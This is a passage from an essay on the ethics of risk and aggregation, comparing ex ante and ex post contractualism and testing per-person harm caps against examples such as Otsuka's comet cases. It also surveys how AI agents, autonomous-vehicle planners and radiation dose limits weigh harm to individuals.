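Unlike in the cases so far, an agent often won't know exactly what each option would do to each person. Suppose it is about to delete a folder that probably has a backup. The owner will lose 60 if there is no backup and nothing if there is one. If the chance of no backup is one in ten, his expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is 6. A cap of 50 on expected harm therefore allows the deletion, but a cap of 50 on actual harm can't be applied until the designer decides how likely a loss above 50 must be before the agent has to stop.

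Philosophers who follow Scanlon disagree about whether to judge a person's complaint by the risk she faces beforehand (the ex ante view) or by the harm that someone ends up suffering (the ex post view). The two views differ most when a great many people each face a tiny risk.

### Forty million people and one leg

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) builds on a series of examples from Otsuka. A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people, and the government has two ways to contain it. If it uses the first, Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, will lose a leg. The second will expose each of forty million Californians to a one-in-forty-million risk of death.

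If we count a lost leg as 60 and death as 100, the risk gives each Californian an expected loss of 100 ÷ 40,000,000, or 0.0000025. A cap of 50 on expected harm to any one person therefore allows the risk and forbids taking the leg. The sum rule favors taking the leg, because one Californian can be expected to die, and 100 is more than 60.

The chance that anyone dies depends on how the forty million risks are connected. Steuwer considers four versions.

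| Version | What happens in California | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one resident with a certain genetic predisposition, whom nobody can identify | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel picks one resident at random and kills her | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | Each resident has a separate gun pointed at her, which has a one-in-forty-million chance of firing | 63% | 1 |
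| Gas | A gas will probably do nothing, but has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing everybody | One in forty million | 1 |

The 63% is the probability that at least one gun fires. Each gun has a probability of 1 − 1/40,000,000 of not firing, so the probability that none of them fires is that number raised to the power of forty million, or about 0.37. Subtracting this from 1 gives about 0.63.

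A cap on expected harm treats the four versions alike. A designer who thinks the cap is too permissive could instead forbid any act with more than, say, a 1% chance of killing someone. That would rule out Dust, Wheel and Guns, but it would allow Gas, the only version that could kill forty million people. If she lowered the threshold to zero, the agent could not send out a delivery van, because there is always some chance that the van will kill someone.

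The cap on expected harm can allow a grave risk to fall entirely on one person. If death counts as 100, an even chance of death is an expected loss of 50, so a cap of 50 would let the agent impose that risk on someone. To prevent this, the designer would have to lower the cap for everything, including modest losses that are certain, or set a separate and much stricter limit for risks of death.

### Judging by the risk beforehand

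Johann Frick and Aaron James both defend ex ante views. Steuwer sets out Frick's main argument, which begins with one person and a vaccine that would protect her from an unpleasant illness but carries a tiny risk of death. If the vaccine is a good bet for her, we may give it to her. If a second person is in the same position and we can vaccinate her too at no extra cost, we may vaccinate both, because their interests don't conflict. We can keep adding people in this way until we have vaccinated forty million, although by then somebody will almost certainly die. Anyone who objects has to explain how a treatment that was right for each person became wrong because so many people received it.

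Unlike the patients, the Californians run their risk for Bob's sake. But Steuwer answers them with the same test he applies to headaches. None of them could justify refusing to call an ambulance for Bob because of a one-in-four-million chance that it would skid and kill her, so none can complain when a government imposes a smaller risk.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried objects that the ex ante view is mostly a less direct way of adding up harms. When everyone faces the same risks and benefits, the option with the lowest expected loss for each person also has the lowest expected total. Fried accepts that the two can differ when risks are uneven, as they are between Bob and the Californians. She thinks such cases are exceptional for bodily harm, because we rarely know enough about who is at greater risk. An AI agent with detailed records on every user might know much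 more about this.

Some people get no benefit from a risky activity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with modern life. Even before any debris falls on him, he can object that air travel puts him in danger and gives him nothing in return. One reply is that Jeb benefits from a broader principle that lets everyone live as they choose, even if some ways of living put others at slight risk. His lack of benefit would make no difference under a cap on expected harm, because the cap would count only the harm he might suffer.

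An ex ante cap also has a loophole. Suppose all 10,001 people in case P have folders large enough to solve the problem, and each would lose 60 if the agent deleted hers. The agent could choose at random which folder to delete. Before the draw, each person's expected loss is about 0.006, far below any likely cap, but afterward one person faces a certain loss of 60.

Frick's Decomposition Test closes the loophole by requiring each action in a series to be justifiable to everyone when it happens. He applies it to medical experiments on people selected by lot. The whole scheme might be a good bet for everyone before the draw, but the experiment inflicts severe hardship on people who have already lost the draw. An agent that followed this test would have to apply the cap again after drawing a name, and could not then delete the folder. But a programmer could easily get around this protection by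 writing a single command that draws the name and deletes the folder.

### Judging by the harm that results

Otsuka would take Bob's leg in both Dust and Wheel. In Dust, a particular Californian is going to die, but we don't know who she is. Her complaint concerns her death, which is worse than the loss of a leg. In Wheel, it is not yet determined who will die, but we know that somebody will.

Defenders of this view also have an answer to the vaccine argument. Steuwer finds it in work by Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who hold that we should decide as we would with full information. If one patient has an undetected allergy that makes the vaccine fatal to her, she would accept it only because she doesn't know about the allergy. A guardian who knew this would not vaccinate her. A guardian of the whole group, who knows that one member has the allergy but not which one, should hesitate for the same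 reason.

Fried thinks the ex post view rules out too much. If each person could foresee what would happen to her, almost any useful activity would face an objection from someone who was going to die from it. Driving, air travel and building a bridge would all be wrong. An agent that could never take part in an activity that might eventually kill someone would be of little use.

An ex post theorist can soften the view by discounting the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that anyone dies. She then weighs Bob's complaint of 60 against a complaint of 100 in Dust and Wheel, 63 in Guns and 0.0000025 in Gas. On this view, we should take Bob's leg in the first three cases and spare it in Gas, although the expected number of deaths is one in all four. Steuwer argues that this gives less weight to a death just because many others would happen with it. If the theorist adds up the forty million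 tiny complaints in Gas to avoid this result, it is hard to see why she should not also add up the football viewers' complaints against Jones.

Steuwer's other objection matters more to a designer who runs many copies of an agent. Suppose a pollutant will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities release a chemical that carries a separate one-in-forty-million risk of death for each resident. If the state decides, the chance of at least one death is 63%. If each county decides for itself, the chance in a county of 450,000 people, such as Santa Barbara, is only about 1.1%. An ex post theorist might therefore forbid the state to release the chemical but allow every county to do so, although each resident would face the same risk either way. Similarly, if an agent has a 2% limit on the chance of a death, its designer could meet the limit by dividing its users among ninety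 copies.

### The doomed and the luckless

Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about Dust and with Frick about Wheel. In Dust, the phrase "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" refers to the same woman whatever the government decides. The one-in-forty-million chance we may assign to each resident of being that woman only reflects our ignorance. The dust is certain to kill her, so her complaint outweighs Bob's. In Wheel, nobody is certain to die until the wheel has stopped. Every resident really does have an excellent chance of survival, so the government may impose the risk.

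Steuwer calls the woman in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless. To show that the difference matters, he retells a story about an Allied air base in the Pacific during the Second World War. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport reported the story but could not confirm it. Only a quarter of the pilots were surviving their missions. Under another plan, half the pilots would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed out of danger. Half the pilots would then have survived, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks this was because it condemned some pilots to certain death.

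Many software faults are more like Dust than like Wheel. A script that mishandles file names containing an apostrophe will damage the same people's files whenever it runs. An agent that knows only that the script damages the files of one user in ten thousand might conclude that each user's 0.01% risk is well within a cap on expected harm. On Steuwer's view, somebody is already certain to have her files damaged, and the agent should give her complaint its full weight even though it cannot identify her.

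This makes the mechanism behind a risk very important. Steuwer can allow a vaccine that kills through a random mutation, but if it kills the same number of people through an unknown genetic trait, he gives the victims' complaints full strength. He defends the distinction on the grounds that we can truthfully tell a victim of the random mutation that she had a good chance of surviving, though it is less clear how much that would comfort her.

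Another difficulty arises if the wheel kills ten people instead of one. Each resident's risk is still only one in four million, so on Steuwer's view we should save Bob's leg, but many people will think ten lives matter more. They would also accept ten expected deaths to spare all forty million Californians a two-month limp, and would save Bob's leg rather than prevent any number of limps. These three judgments form a cycle. Steuwer rejects the first, that the ten lives matter more than Bob's leg. He adds that some number of deaths may be so great that we should depart from the theory, just as moderates allow exceptions to constraints on harming. A limit on expected harm would then need an exception for large totals.

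Several philosophers have tried to combine the two perspectives. Scanlon took an ex post view in 1998, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia he and most other contractualists now prefer an ex ante or mixed one. Kamm's ambulance cases suggest why. Many people would let a city's ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Most would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian she can see, even if her five passengers would die because of the delay.

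Walen, in *Risks and Weak Aggregation*, would judge by prospects when people's interests do not conflict and by outcomes when a conflict is known. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes comparing both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. A designer imitating these views could set one limit on each person's expected harm and another on the chance that anyone suffers a grave harm. The second limit would still allow Gas, and it would still depend on how the designer divided up the users.

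Permission to impose a risk also doesn't settle what is owed to the people it harms. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. A designer could accept a cap on expected harm and still think the operator owes something to a user who is harmed.

### Small risks and many headaches

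Risk also causes trouble for relevance views. Lazar notes that many people would save one life rather than prevent any number of headaches, but also think that, in a single choice, we should cure enough headaches rather than remove a sufficiently small risk of death. They also think we may go on making such choices, even though we know that some of the risks will eventually result in deaths. Lazar argues that we can keep all three judgments only by considering both the risks beforehand and the harms that result.

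Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses judgments of this kind to argue that no relevance view can be adequate. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, retells the argument with a corridor. A vast number of people with headaches are on the left, and equally many healthy people are on the right. As we walk along, we pass one button for each pair. Pressing it cures the headache of the person on the left and gives the person on the right one ticket in an enormous lottery. If a ticket wins, its holder dies. Each press seems right, since we accept a comparable risk to other people when we drive to the shops to buy aspirin for a stranger. But if we press every button, we cure a vast number of headaches by killing one person, which relevance views forbid.

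A cap on expected harm avoids the contradiction because it allows us to press one button or all of them. But accepting the cap means giving up the judgment that a life outweighs any number of headaches, at least when nobody knows whose life it is.

Wu shows that the problem does not depend on risk. Suppose we hold that 40 arms outweigh two lives and 1,600 fingers outweigh 80 arms, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. Over three days, we have to choose between different groups of people.

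| Day | Whom we can save | What the relevance view requires |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

By Wednesday evening we have saved one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If we had made the opposite choice each day, we would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu thinks defenders of relevance can answer this by deciding how an agent should choose over time. An agent taking what Wu calls the Immediate Perspective considers only what the present choice will change. Nothing it does on Monday can affect the people whose fingers are at stake on Tuesday, so they give it no reason to act differently. An agent taking the Planning Perspective compares whole sequences of choices and follows the best one, even if some steps would be wrong on their own.

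Horton objects to both perspectives. The Immediate Perspective seems to require the three choices but forbid someone to bring about the same result in one step on Monday, which would be absurd. The Planning Perspective makes the right choice on Monday depend on whether the rescuer will live until Wednesday, which also seems absurd. Wu replies that each objection is persuasive only if the other perspective is attractive, so a defender who firmly chooses one perspective need not accept the objection to it. That is a fair reply to the charge of contradiction, but the defender must still accept one of the two odd results.

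### Twenty small losses to one person

Suppose an agent cancels the same woman's bookings twenty times, and she loses 10 each time. Each loss is well within a cap of 50, but together they come to 200, more than three times what the owner of the folder would lose in case P. Someone can object to adding up different people's losses without objecting to adding up hers, and Scanlon doesn't object to the latter.

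An obvious repair is to keep a running total of each person's losses. With the limit at 50, the agent may cancel five bookings but not a sixth. This works fairly well for one agent over a fixed period. But if the total never resets, small losses will gradually use up everyone's allowance, and if it resets each January, the woman can lose 50 in December and 50 more a few weeks later.

The repair fails if twenty separate agents each cancel one of the same woman's bookings. Each agent records a loss of 10 and comes nowhere near its limit, but she loses 200 in total. In the case of the Californian counties, by contrast, splitting up the decision made no resident worse off. Yet if no agent could have known about the others, it is hard to say which of them wronged her.

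A shared record would solve that problem. A company that hosts all twenty agents could keep one, but agents from unrelated companies would first have to recognise that they were dealing with the same woman and tell each other what they had done to her, which she might resent more than a cancelled booking. Even a perfect record would not settle which agents may use up her allowance. If agents on trivial errands have already used all 50, a hospital's agent would not be allowed to delay her even briefly, however urgent its task.

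A limit on each person's running total of harm can shift serious harm onto other people. Suppose a woman has already lost 50, the most the limit allows, and an agent must either delay her at a cost of 0.01 or take 45 from a man who has lost nothing. The limit forbids the delay, so the man loses 45. The largest-complaint rule has the same problem if it is applied to running totals. The largest total would be 50.01 if the agent delayed her and 50 if it took 45 from him, so the rule also favors taking 45 from him.

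The priority view gives a more sensible result in this case. The agent can give her new loss somewhat more weight because of what she has already borne, and still see that 0.01 is far less than 45. Running totals are therefore useful for tracking how people have fared, but turning them into a fixed limit brings back the jump at the cap.

### A thousand choices

Repetition can also count in favor of harming the one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices that affect the same 1,000 people. In each choice, it must take either 60 units from one person, a different one each time, or 0.1 units from everyone. Over all the choices, each person loses 60 units if the agent always harms the one and 100 if it always harms everyone.

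An agent that follows the sum rule harms the one person, because his loss of 60 is smaller than the others' combined loss of 100. The agent would spare him under the per-person cap, the largest-complaint rule or the relevance rule. It would also spare him under a penalty on squared harms, because his squared loss is 3,600 and the others' squared losses add up to 10. But if the agent spares the one person every time, over a thousand decisions everybody loses 0.1 a thousand times, or 100 in total.

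| What the agent always does | Loss to each person | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 60 from the one | 60 | 60,000 |
| Takes 0.1 from everyone | 100 | 100,000 |

All 1,000 people would be better off if the agent had never spared anyone, so a defender of the protection can't justify the extra losses by saying that they saved someone from something worse.

Adding a running total of 50 to the cap does not help. After 500 choices, everyone has lost 50, so both options are forbidden from then on. If the agent falls back on comparing totals, it takes 60 from each of the 500 people who have not yet had their turn. They end up losing 110 each, while the others lose 50.

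Defenders of the largest-complaint rule can reasonably reply that it should be applied to the whole series. The largest loss is 60 under one policy and 100 under the other, so the rule requires the agent to take 60 from each person in turn. The relevance rule gives the same answer. Neither rule adds one person's loss to another's, because the 100 is what a single person loses over time. Wu suggests a reason for treating this example differently from the three days of rescues. The separateness of persons may forbid an agent to combine its reasons across choices that affect different people, but the agent may combine them when the choices repeatedly affect the same people.

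A defender of the cap can also apply it to each person's total loss over the whole series, but a cap of 50 would then forbid both policies. It would have to be at least 60 to allow the better one, or at least 120 if every loss in the example were twice as large. To find a workable level, the designer must first compare how much each person would lose under each policy, and after that comparison she will already know which policy to choose.

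Planning carries its own risk, because the agent may not get to finish the series. Suppose it takes 60 from each of the first 300 people, and a new operator then tells it to spare the one in each of the remaining 700 choices. Those 300 people lose 130 each, which is more than anyone would have lost if the agent had spared the one from the beginning. Horton's worry about the rescuer who may not live until Wednesday applies here. The first person can reasonably ask why she should lose 60 for a plan that someone may later abandon.

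If nobody knew the order of the turns, the agent could answer her. Each choice would give her a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 60, an expected loss of 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 she would lose for certain if the agent spared the one. So taking 60 from the one would be the better bet for everybody, even if there were only one choice. But once she knows that she is first, this answer no longer works, and Frick's Decomposition Test protects her. It then protects the second person, and the third, and by the end everyone has lost 100. Someone who accepts the test must either accept this result or allow a plan that benefits everyone to justify a step that could not be justified on its own.

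The argument for the plan also depends on the large loss falling on different people each time. If the same man had the largest folder on the server in all 1,000 choices, an agent that always took 60 from the one would make him lose 60,000, while if it always spared him, everyone would lose 100. He would then have by far the strongest complaint, and the rules that spare him each time would be correct. An agent that kept a record of past losses could at least notice when it was about to take 60 from the same person a second time.

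## Sums, worst cases and individual limits in existing systems

Researchers who build agents have to turn ideas like these into formulas that software can compute. Most of the formulas below use a sum, a worst case or a weighted mixture of several principles. One planner for self-driving cars also limits the risk it may impose, which is the closest any of these systems comes to a per-person cap.

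### Rewards that include other people

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues based an agent's reward partly on other people's welfare, beginning with an agent that works alone. Once it finishes, other people or machines use the world it leaves behind, and V_i is the total reward that person i can then expect to collect. At each step, the agent receives its own task reward multiplied by a coefficient, α₁. On the last step, it also receives a bonus that depends on the V_i.

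The researchers proposed several formulas for this bonus. In the first three, the agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it gives each V_i a probability, p_i. In the last two, it knows who the people are, and the designer gives each person a separate coefficient, α_i. The table applies the formulas, with all p_i equal and all α_i equal, to case P, where the agent must take either 60 from the owner of a folder or 0.01 from each of 10,000 other people.

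| What the bonus rewards | Formula | P, if everyone starts at 100 | P, if the owner starts at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' expected returns | α₂ × sum of p_i × V_i | Harms the one | Harms the one |
| The worst possible return | α₂ × lowest V_i that has any probability | Spares the one | Harms the one |
| Expected returns, with no credit for gains | α₂ × sum of p_i × (the smaller of V_i and its starting value) | Harms the one | Harms the one |
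| Returns of particular people | Sum of α_i × V_i | Harms the one | Harms the one |
| The return of whoever is worst off | Lowest α_i × V_i | Spares the one | Harms the one |

The third formula is a summed penalty in another form. The smaller of V_i and its starting value equals the starting value minus whatever the person has lost. Since the agent can't change the starting values, it gets the largest bonus by minimising total expected loss. The formula measures losses relative to the starting state, not relative to inaction.

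The second and fifth formulas both use a minimum, but they treat uncertainty differently. Suppose a user has a 99% chance of ending up at 100 and a 1% chance of ending up at 0 because a lost file matters to him far more than it seems to. The second formula uses the 0, while the fifth averages the possibilities first and uses 99. Both are forms of maximin, which ignores how much people lose, so neither protects an owner who starts at 200.

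Under all five formulas, a large enough task reward can also outweigh any harm. In an experiment that shows how this works, two agents in a small simulated world needed the same key to enter a factory and make a box, and each lost a point for every step it took. The second agent followed a fixed plan. The first learned by trial and error, and its reward included the second agent's reward multiplied by a weight.

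| Weight on the second agent's reward | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

With the lowest weights, the first agent left with the key, and the second couldn't finish. By returning the key, the first agent would have lost 1 point and saved the second 90, so returning it was worthwhile only if the weight was above 1/90. With a weight above 1, the first agent waited and let the second use the key first, giving up 8 points so that the second could gain 8. The weight sets the most the first agent will give up for each point of benefit to the second. Even with a weight of 1, the first agent would have kept the key if returning it had meant losing more than 90 points.

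### A doll and a garden

In another experiment, several agents wanted to play with a doll. They entered from different places and again lost a point for every step. The first agent could move the doll before the others arrived, and its reward gave the bonus ten times the weight of its own score. Where it left the doll depended on the formula:

- When the bonus rewarded expected returns, it left the doll close to most of the others.
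- When the bonus rewarded the worst possible return, it left the doll where the agent farthest away would have the shortest walk.
- When the bonus gave no credit for gains, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one of the others.

Unlike all three, a cap of, say, eight extra steps per person would have let the agent leave the doll anywhere that lengthened nobody's walk by more than eight steps. The agent would then have needed another rule to choose among those places.

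A designer might try to protect one person by giving her score a heavy weight, but the garden experiment shows that this can burden someone else. Three agents each had the goal of reaching an exit, and the shortest path crossed a garden belonging to the second, who lost 20 points if anyone walked through it. The first agent gave equal weight to its own score and the third agent's. When it gave the owner's score no weight, it crossed the garden. With a weight of 1, it walked around. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 points on a fence, which forced the third agent to walk around too. The 20 points the owner would lose if the third agent crossed now counted as 200, which outweighed the 50 points for the fence and the points lost to the detour. The formula doesn't limit how long a detour the third agent may have to make for the owner's sake.

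These results assume that one point means the same for everyone. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales. They think it may be difficult to find coefficients that correct for this. A cap has the same problem, because it works as intended only if a loss of 50 is equally bad for everyone it protects.

Some other research on side effects leaves out who bears the harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) classifies side effects by seven properties, including severity, reversibility and frequency. None of the seven covers how many people are harmed or how the harm is divided among them.

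Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots that cause problems only in combination, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor calculates one penalty for the robots' combined actions. If the penalty exceeds a tolerance level, the system divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it, and they all plan again. Such a monitor could help when twenty agents each cancel one of the same woman's bookings. But the tolerance level applies to the joint penalty, so the system would not distinguish twenty cancellations for one woman from one cancellation for each of twenty people unless the designer built that difference into the penalty.

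### Why expected harm can mislead

A designer who keeps adding up harms may still want to change what goes into the sum. Beckers and colleagues describe two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One policy harms only poor African-Americans, while the other harms people at random. Most of us would judge the two very differently, although the total harm is the same. We may also object more to a policy that is certain to harm one particular person than to one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

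One remedy, which they take from Heidari and colleagues, is to replace each probability p with a weight, w(p), before adding up the expected harms. Whether this protects a single victim depends on w. Suppose an agent must choose between causing one unit of harm to one person for certain and exposing each of 100 people to a 1% risk of the same harm. If w(p) is p², the certain harm counts as 1 and the shared risk counts as 0.01 in total. If w(p) is the square root of p, the certain harm still counts as 1 but the shared risk counts as 10, so an agent minimizing the total would harm the one person. Heidari and colleagues give small probabilities extra weight, as the square root does. Neither weighting protects the owner of the folder in P, because all the losses there are certain and so have the same weight.

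Beckers and colleagues use weights mainly to explain people's preferences. In one example, a driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. A fast, safe trip is worth 1 to the passenger, a slow, safe trip is worth 0.9, and death is worth −1,000,000. If we measure harm from a default of 1, the expected harm is about 1 at the higher speed and 0.6 at the lower one, so the car should drive slowly. But most people in the example want it to drive at the limit, even after hearing the figures. If such small risks have a weight of zero, the harm falls to 0 at the higher speed and 0.1 at the lower one, so the car should drive at the limit, as most people want.

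This explains the preference but does not justify it. On these figures, driving at the limit kills one more person for every two million trips, and an agent that gave the risk no weight would ignore all those deaths.

Beckers and colleagues give a similar answer to Norcross's chain, which goes from one death to tiny risks for five million people, and then to five million headaches. They think people exaggerate the risk in the first comparison, where it comes from a poisonous gas, and ignore it in the second, where it comes from driving to get headache pills. That may well be why both comparisons seem right. But about five people would die in either case, so a designer would still need a reason to treat the two risks differently.

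Their fixed penalty for harming a protected group looks more like a cap, since one person can count as a group. It applies if the average harm to a group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a set margin. If the margin in P is 50, the owner's loss of 60 triggers the penalty, because the population average is only 0.006. If the penalty is more than 40, the agent slows the service instead.

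But the margin measures inequality, not harm. Suppose the agent must take 60 from one of 100 people or 60 each from all 100. If it harms only one, his loss is 59.4 above the average, and the agent incurs the penalty. If it harms everyone, nobody's loss is above the average, and it incurs none. The agent compares 60 plus the penalty with 6,000, so if the penalty is more than 5,940, it harms all 100. The other 99 people then each lose 60 with no benefit to the first. A cap of 50 would forbid both options, and an agent that then fell back on the smaller total would harm only one person. A designer could repair the penalty by comparing each person's loss with a fixed level instead of the average, but the result would be very close to a cap.

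### A self-driving car with a limit on risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine a limit with several ways of comparing options in one program. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car and calculates the risk each path poses to each road user. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner estimates harm from the masses and speeds involved, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It ignores personal characteristics such as age and gender.

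The planner first sets aside any path that exceeds a "maximum acceptable risk". If overtaking a cyclist would be too dangerous, for example, the car stays behind. It then compares the remaining paths by their cost in comfort, travel time and risk. The cost for risk has four parts:

- the average risk to all road users;
- the average difference in risk between any two of them;
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is;
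- a reduction for road users who are themselves responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

Geisslinger and colleagues call the third part maximin, but it is closer to the largest-complaint rule because it measures how much harm a collision would do, not how well off people would be afterward.

The second part can make the planner add risk that helps nobody. Suppose that on one path a cyclist has a risk of 0.02 and the car's passenger a risk of 0. The average is 0.01 and the difference is 0.02, so with equal weights the two parts add up to 0.03. On another path, the cyclist's risk is the same but the passenger's is 0.01. The average is now 0.015 and the difference is 0.01, which add up to 0.025. If everything else is equal, the planner chooses the second path, although it is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist. An agent that minimised the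 sum of the two people's risks would choose the first path.

The maximum acceptable risk works like a cap, because the planner applies it before comparing costs. But it limits risk, not the harm that someone ends up suffering. If every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and travel time and chooses the path with the lowest cost for risk. It avoids the difficulty in case S, where a cap forbade every option, only because its designers gave it this second rule. The designers did not choose a value for the limit. They think it should come from a social consensus, and that different countries or even different people might want different values.

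The planner also starts again after every time step, and its formulas don't include the risks someone has already faced. A car could therefore expose the same cyclist to one acceptable risk after another.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, giving its principles equal weight. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which did not consider risk. They left out the adjustment for responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical and selfish planners both did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed others to significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These two groups still faced higher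 risks than people in vehicles because a collision would hurt them more.

The harm from the simulated accidents mostly followed the same pattern. But harm to other road users as a whole was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, and there were few accidents to compare. The experiment therefore gives some support for considering everyone's risk. Designers can't tell from it how much the limit contributed, because the ethical planner combined the limit with the other principles.

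A follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), looked more closely at the limit. The researchers tried to estimate how much risk people accept by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport. In another simulation of 2,000 scenarios, they found that lower limits can reduce the risks in the car's planned paths. This is the nearest thing to a tested cap, but it limits risk, and none of these researchers reports testing a fixed limit on the harm an agent may actually do to one person.

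More recent work on driving is about whose risk the car should reduce. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) says that risk usually means potential harm to the automated car itself, and proposes a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. A planner that minimised a cyclist's risk would protect her better than one that minimised the car's own, but it would not limit the risk to anyone else.

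### Comparing reasons instead of totals

Other researchers have tried to build Scanlon's theory into software. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* describes a household agent that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. While talking to the smoker's partner, the agent must decide whether to reveal this. Each person's reasons have a weight, and a reason enters the comparison only if its weight is at least 2. The smoker's reason is privacy, which has a weight of 3. The partner's reason is autonomy, since knowing about the cigarette would help the partner make informed choices, and it has a weight of 2. The agent follows the stronger reason and keeps the secret.

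The number of reasons on each side makes no difference. If ten relatives each had a reason with a weight of 2, the agent would still say nothing. This is the largest-complaint rule applied to reasons instead of losses. The fixed minimum weight of 2 excludes weak reasons but does not limit harm. If the partner's reason also had a weight of 3, the two arguments would defeat each other and the agent would have no answer, even if ten relatives agreed with the partner. Scanlon, by contrast, wanted to use numbers to settle such ties.

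The researchers point out that people could manipulate the result, because the weights come directly from their preferences. In P, a user who gave a momentary delay a weight of 61 would prevail over the folder's owner. Exaggeration could also distort a sum, but here a single false report can be enough to change the result. The framework also evaluates one action at a time and does not track cumulative effects. The researchers illustrate it with the cigarette example and report no experiments.

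An agent described as contractualist may still add up benefits across people. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach through a fair process, using simpler methods when time or computing power is short. The possible objectives it lists include both a solution that nobody could reasonably reject and simple aggregate benefit.

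A designer could also borrow a standard from the law. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI agents owe the public reasonable care, the caution a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances. An agent would have to avoid foreseeable harm in the legal sense, such as harm from breaking criminal law. This standard sets no maximum loss. Like Nozick's account of rights, it could forbid an act that does little harm and permit one that does a great deal.

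### Limits on radiation doses

Radiation protection combines fixed limits for individuals with a general duty to reduce exposure. Many countries base their rules on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection. In 2007, the Commission recommended a limit of 1 millisievert a year for members of the public, on top of natural background radiation, and an average of no more than 20 a year over five years for workers, with no more than 50 in any one year. (The sievert measures radiation dose by its likely damage to health.) Operators must also keep the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as they reasonably can, taking economic and social factors into account.

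The Commission assumes that even a small dose carries some risk of cancer, so a dose below the limit is still worth reducing. But an operator who only tried to reduce overall exposure might give a few people very high doses. The Commission therefore also restricts individual doses to avoid severely unequal results.

Suppose a repair would expose either one worker to 60 millisieverts or ten workers to 7 each. The totals are 60 and 70, so an operator who looked only at totals would send one worker. The limit forbids this, just as a cap of 50 protects the owner of the folder in P.

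Dose limits are easier to apply than a cap on everything an agent might do to people, because instruments can measure doses, doses from different sources have a common unit, and employers can keep a record for each worker. The limits also restrict the risk of illness, not the illness itself. The Commission estimates the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert, so a dose of 1 millisievert adds a risk of about one in 20,000, and 20 millisieverts adds about one in 1,000.

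These limits do not apply to patients, who receive radiation for their own benefit. In an emergency, the Commission would also let informed volunteers exceed them to save lives, if the benefit to others clearly outweighs the risk to the volunteers.
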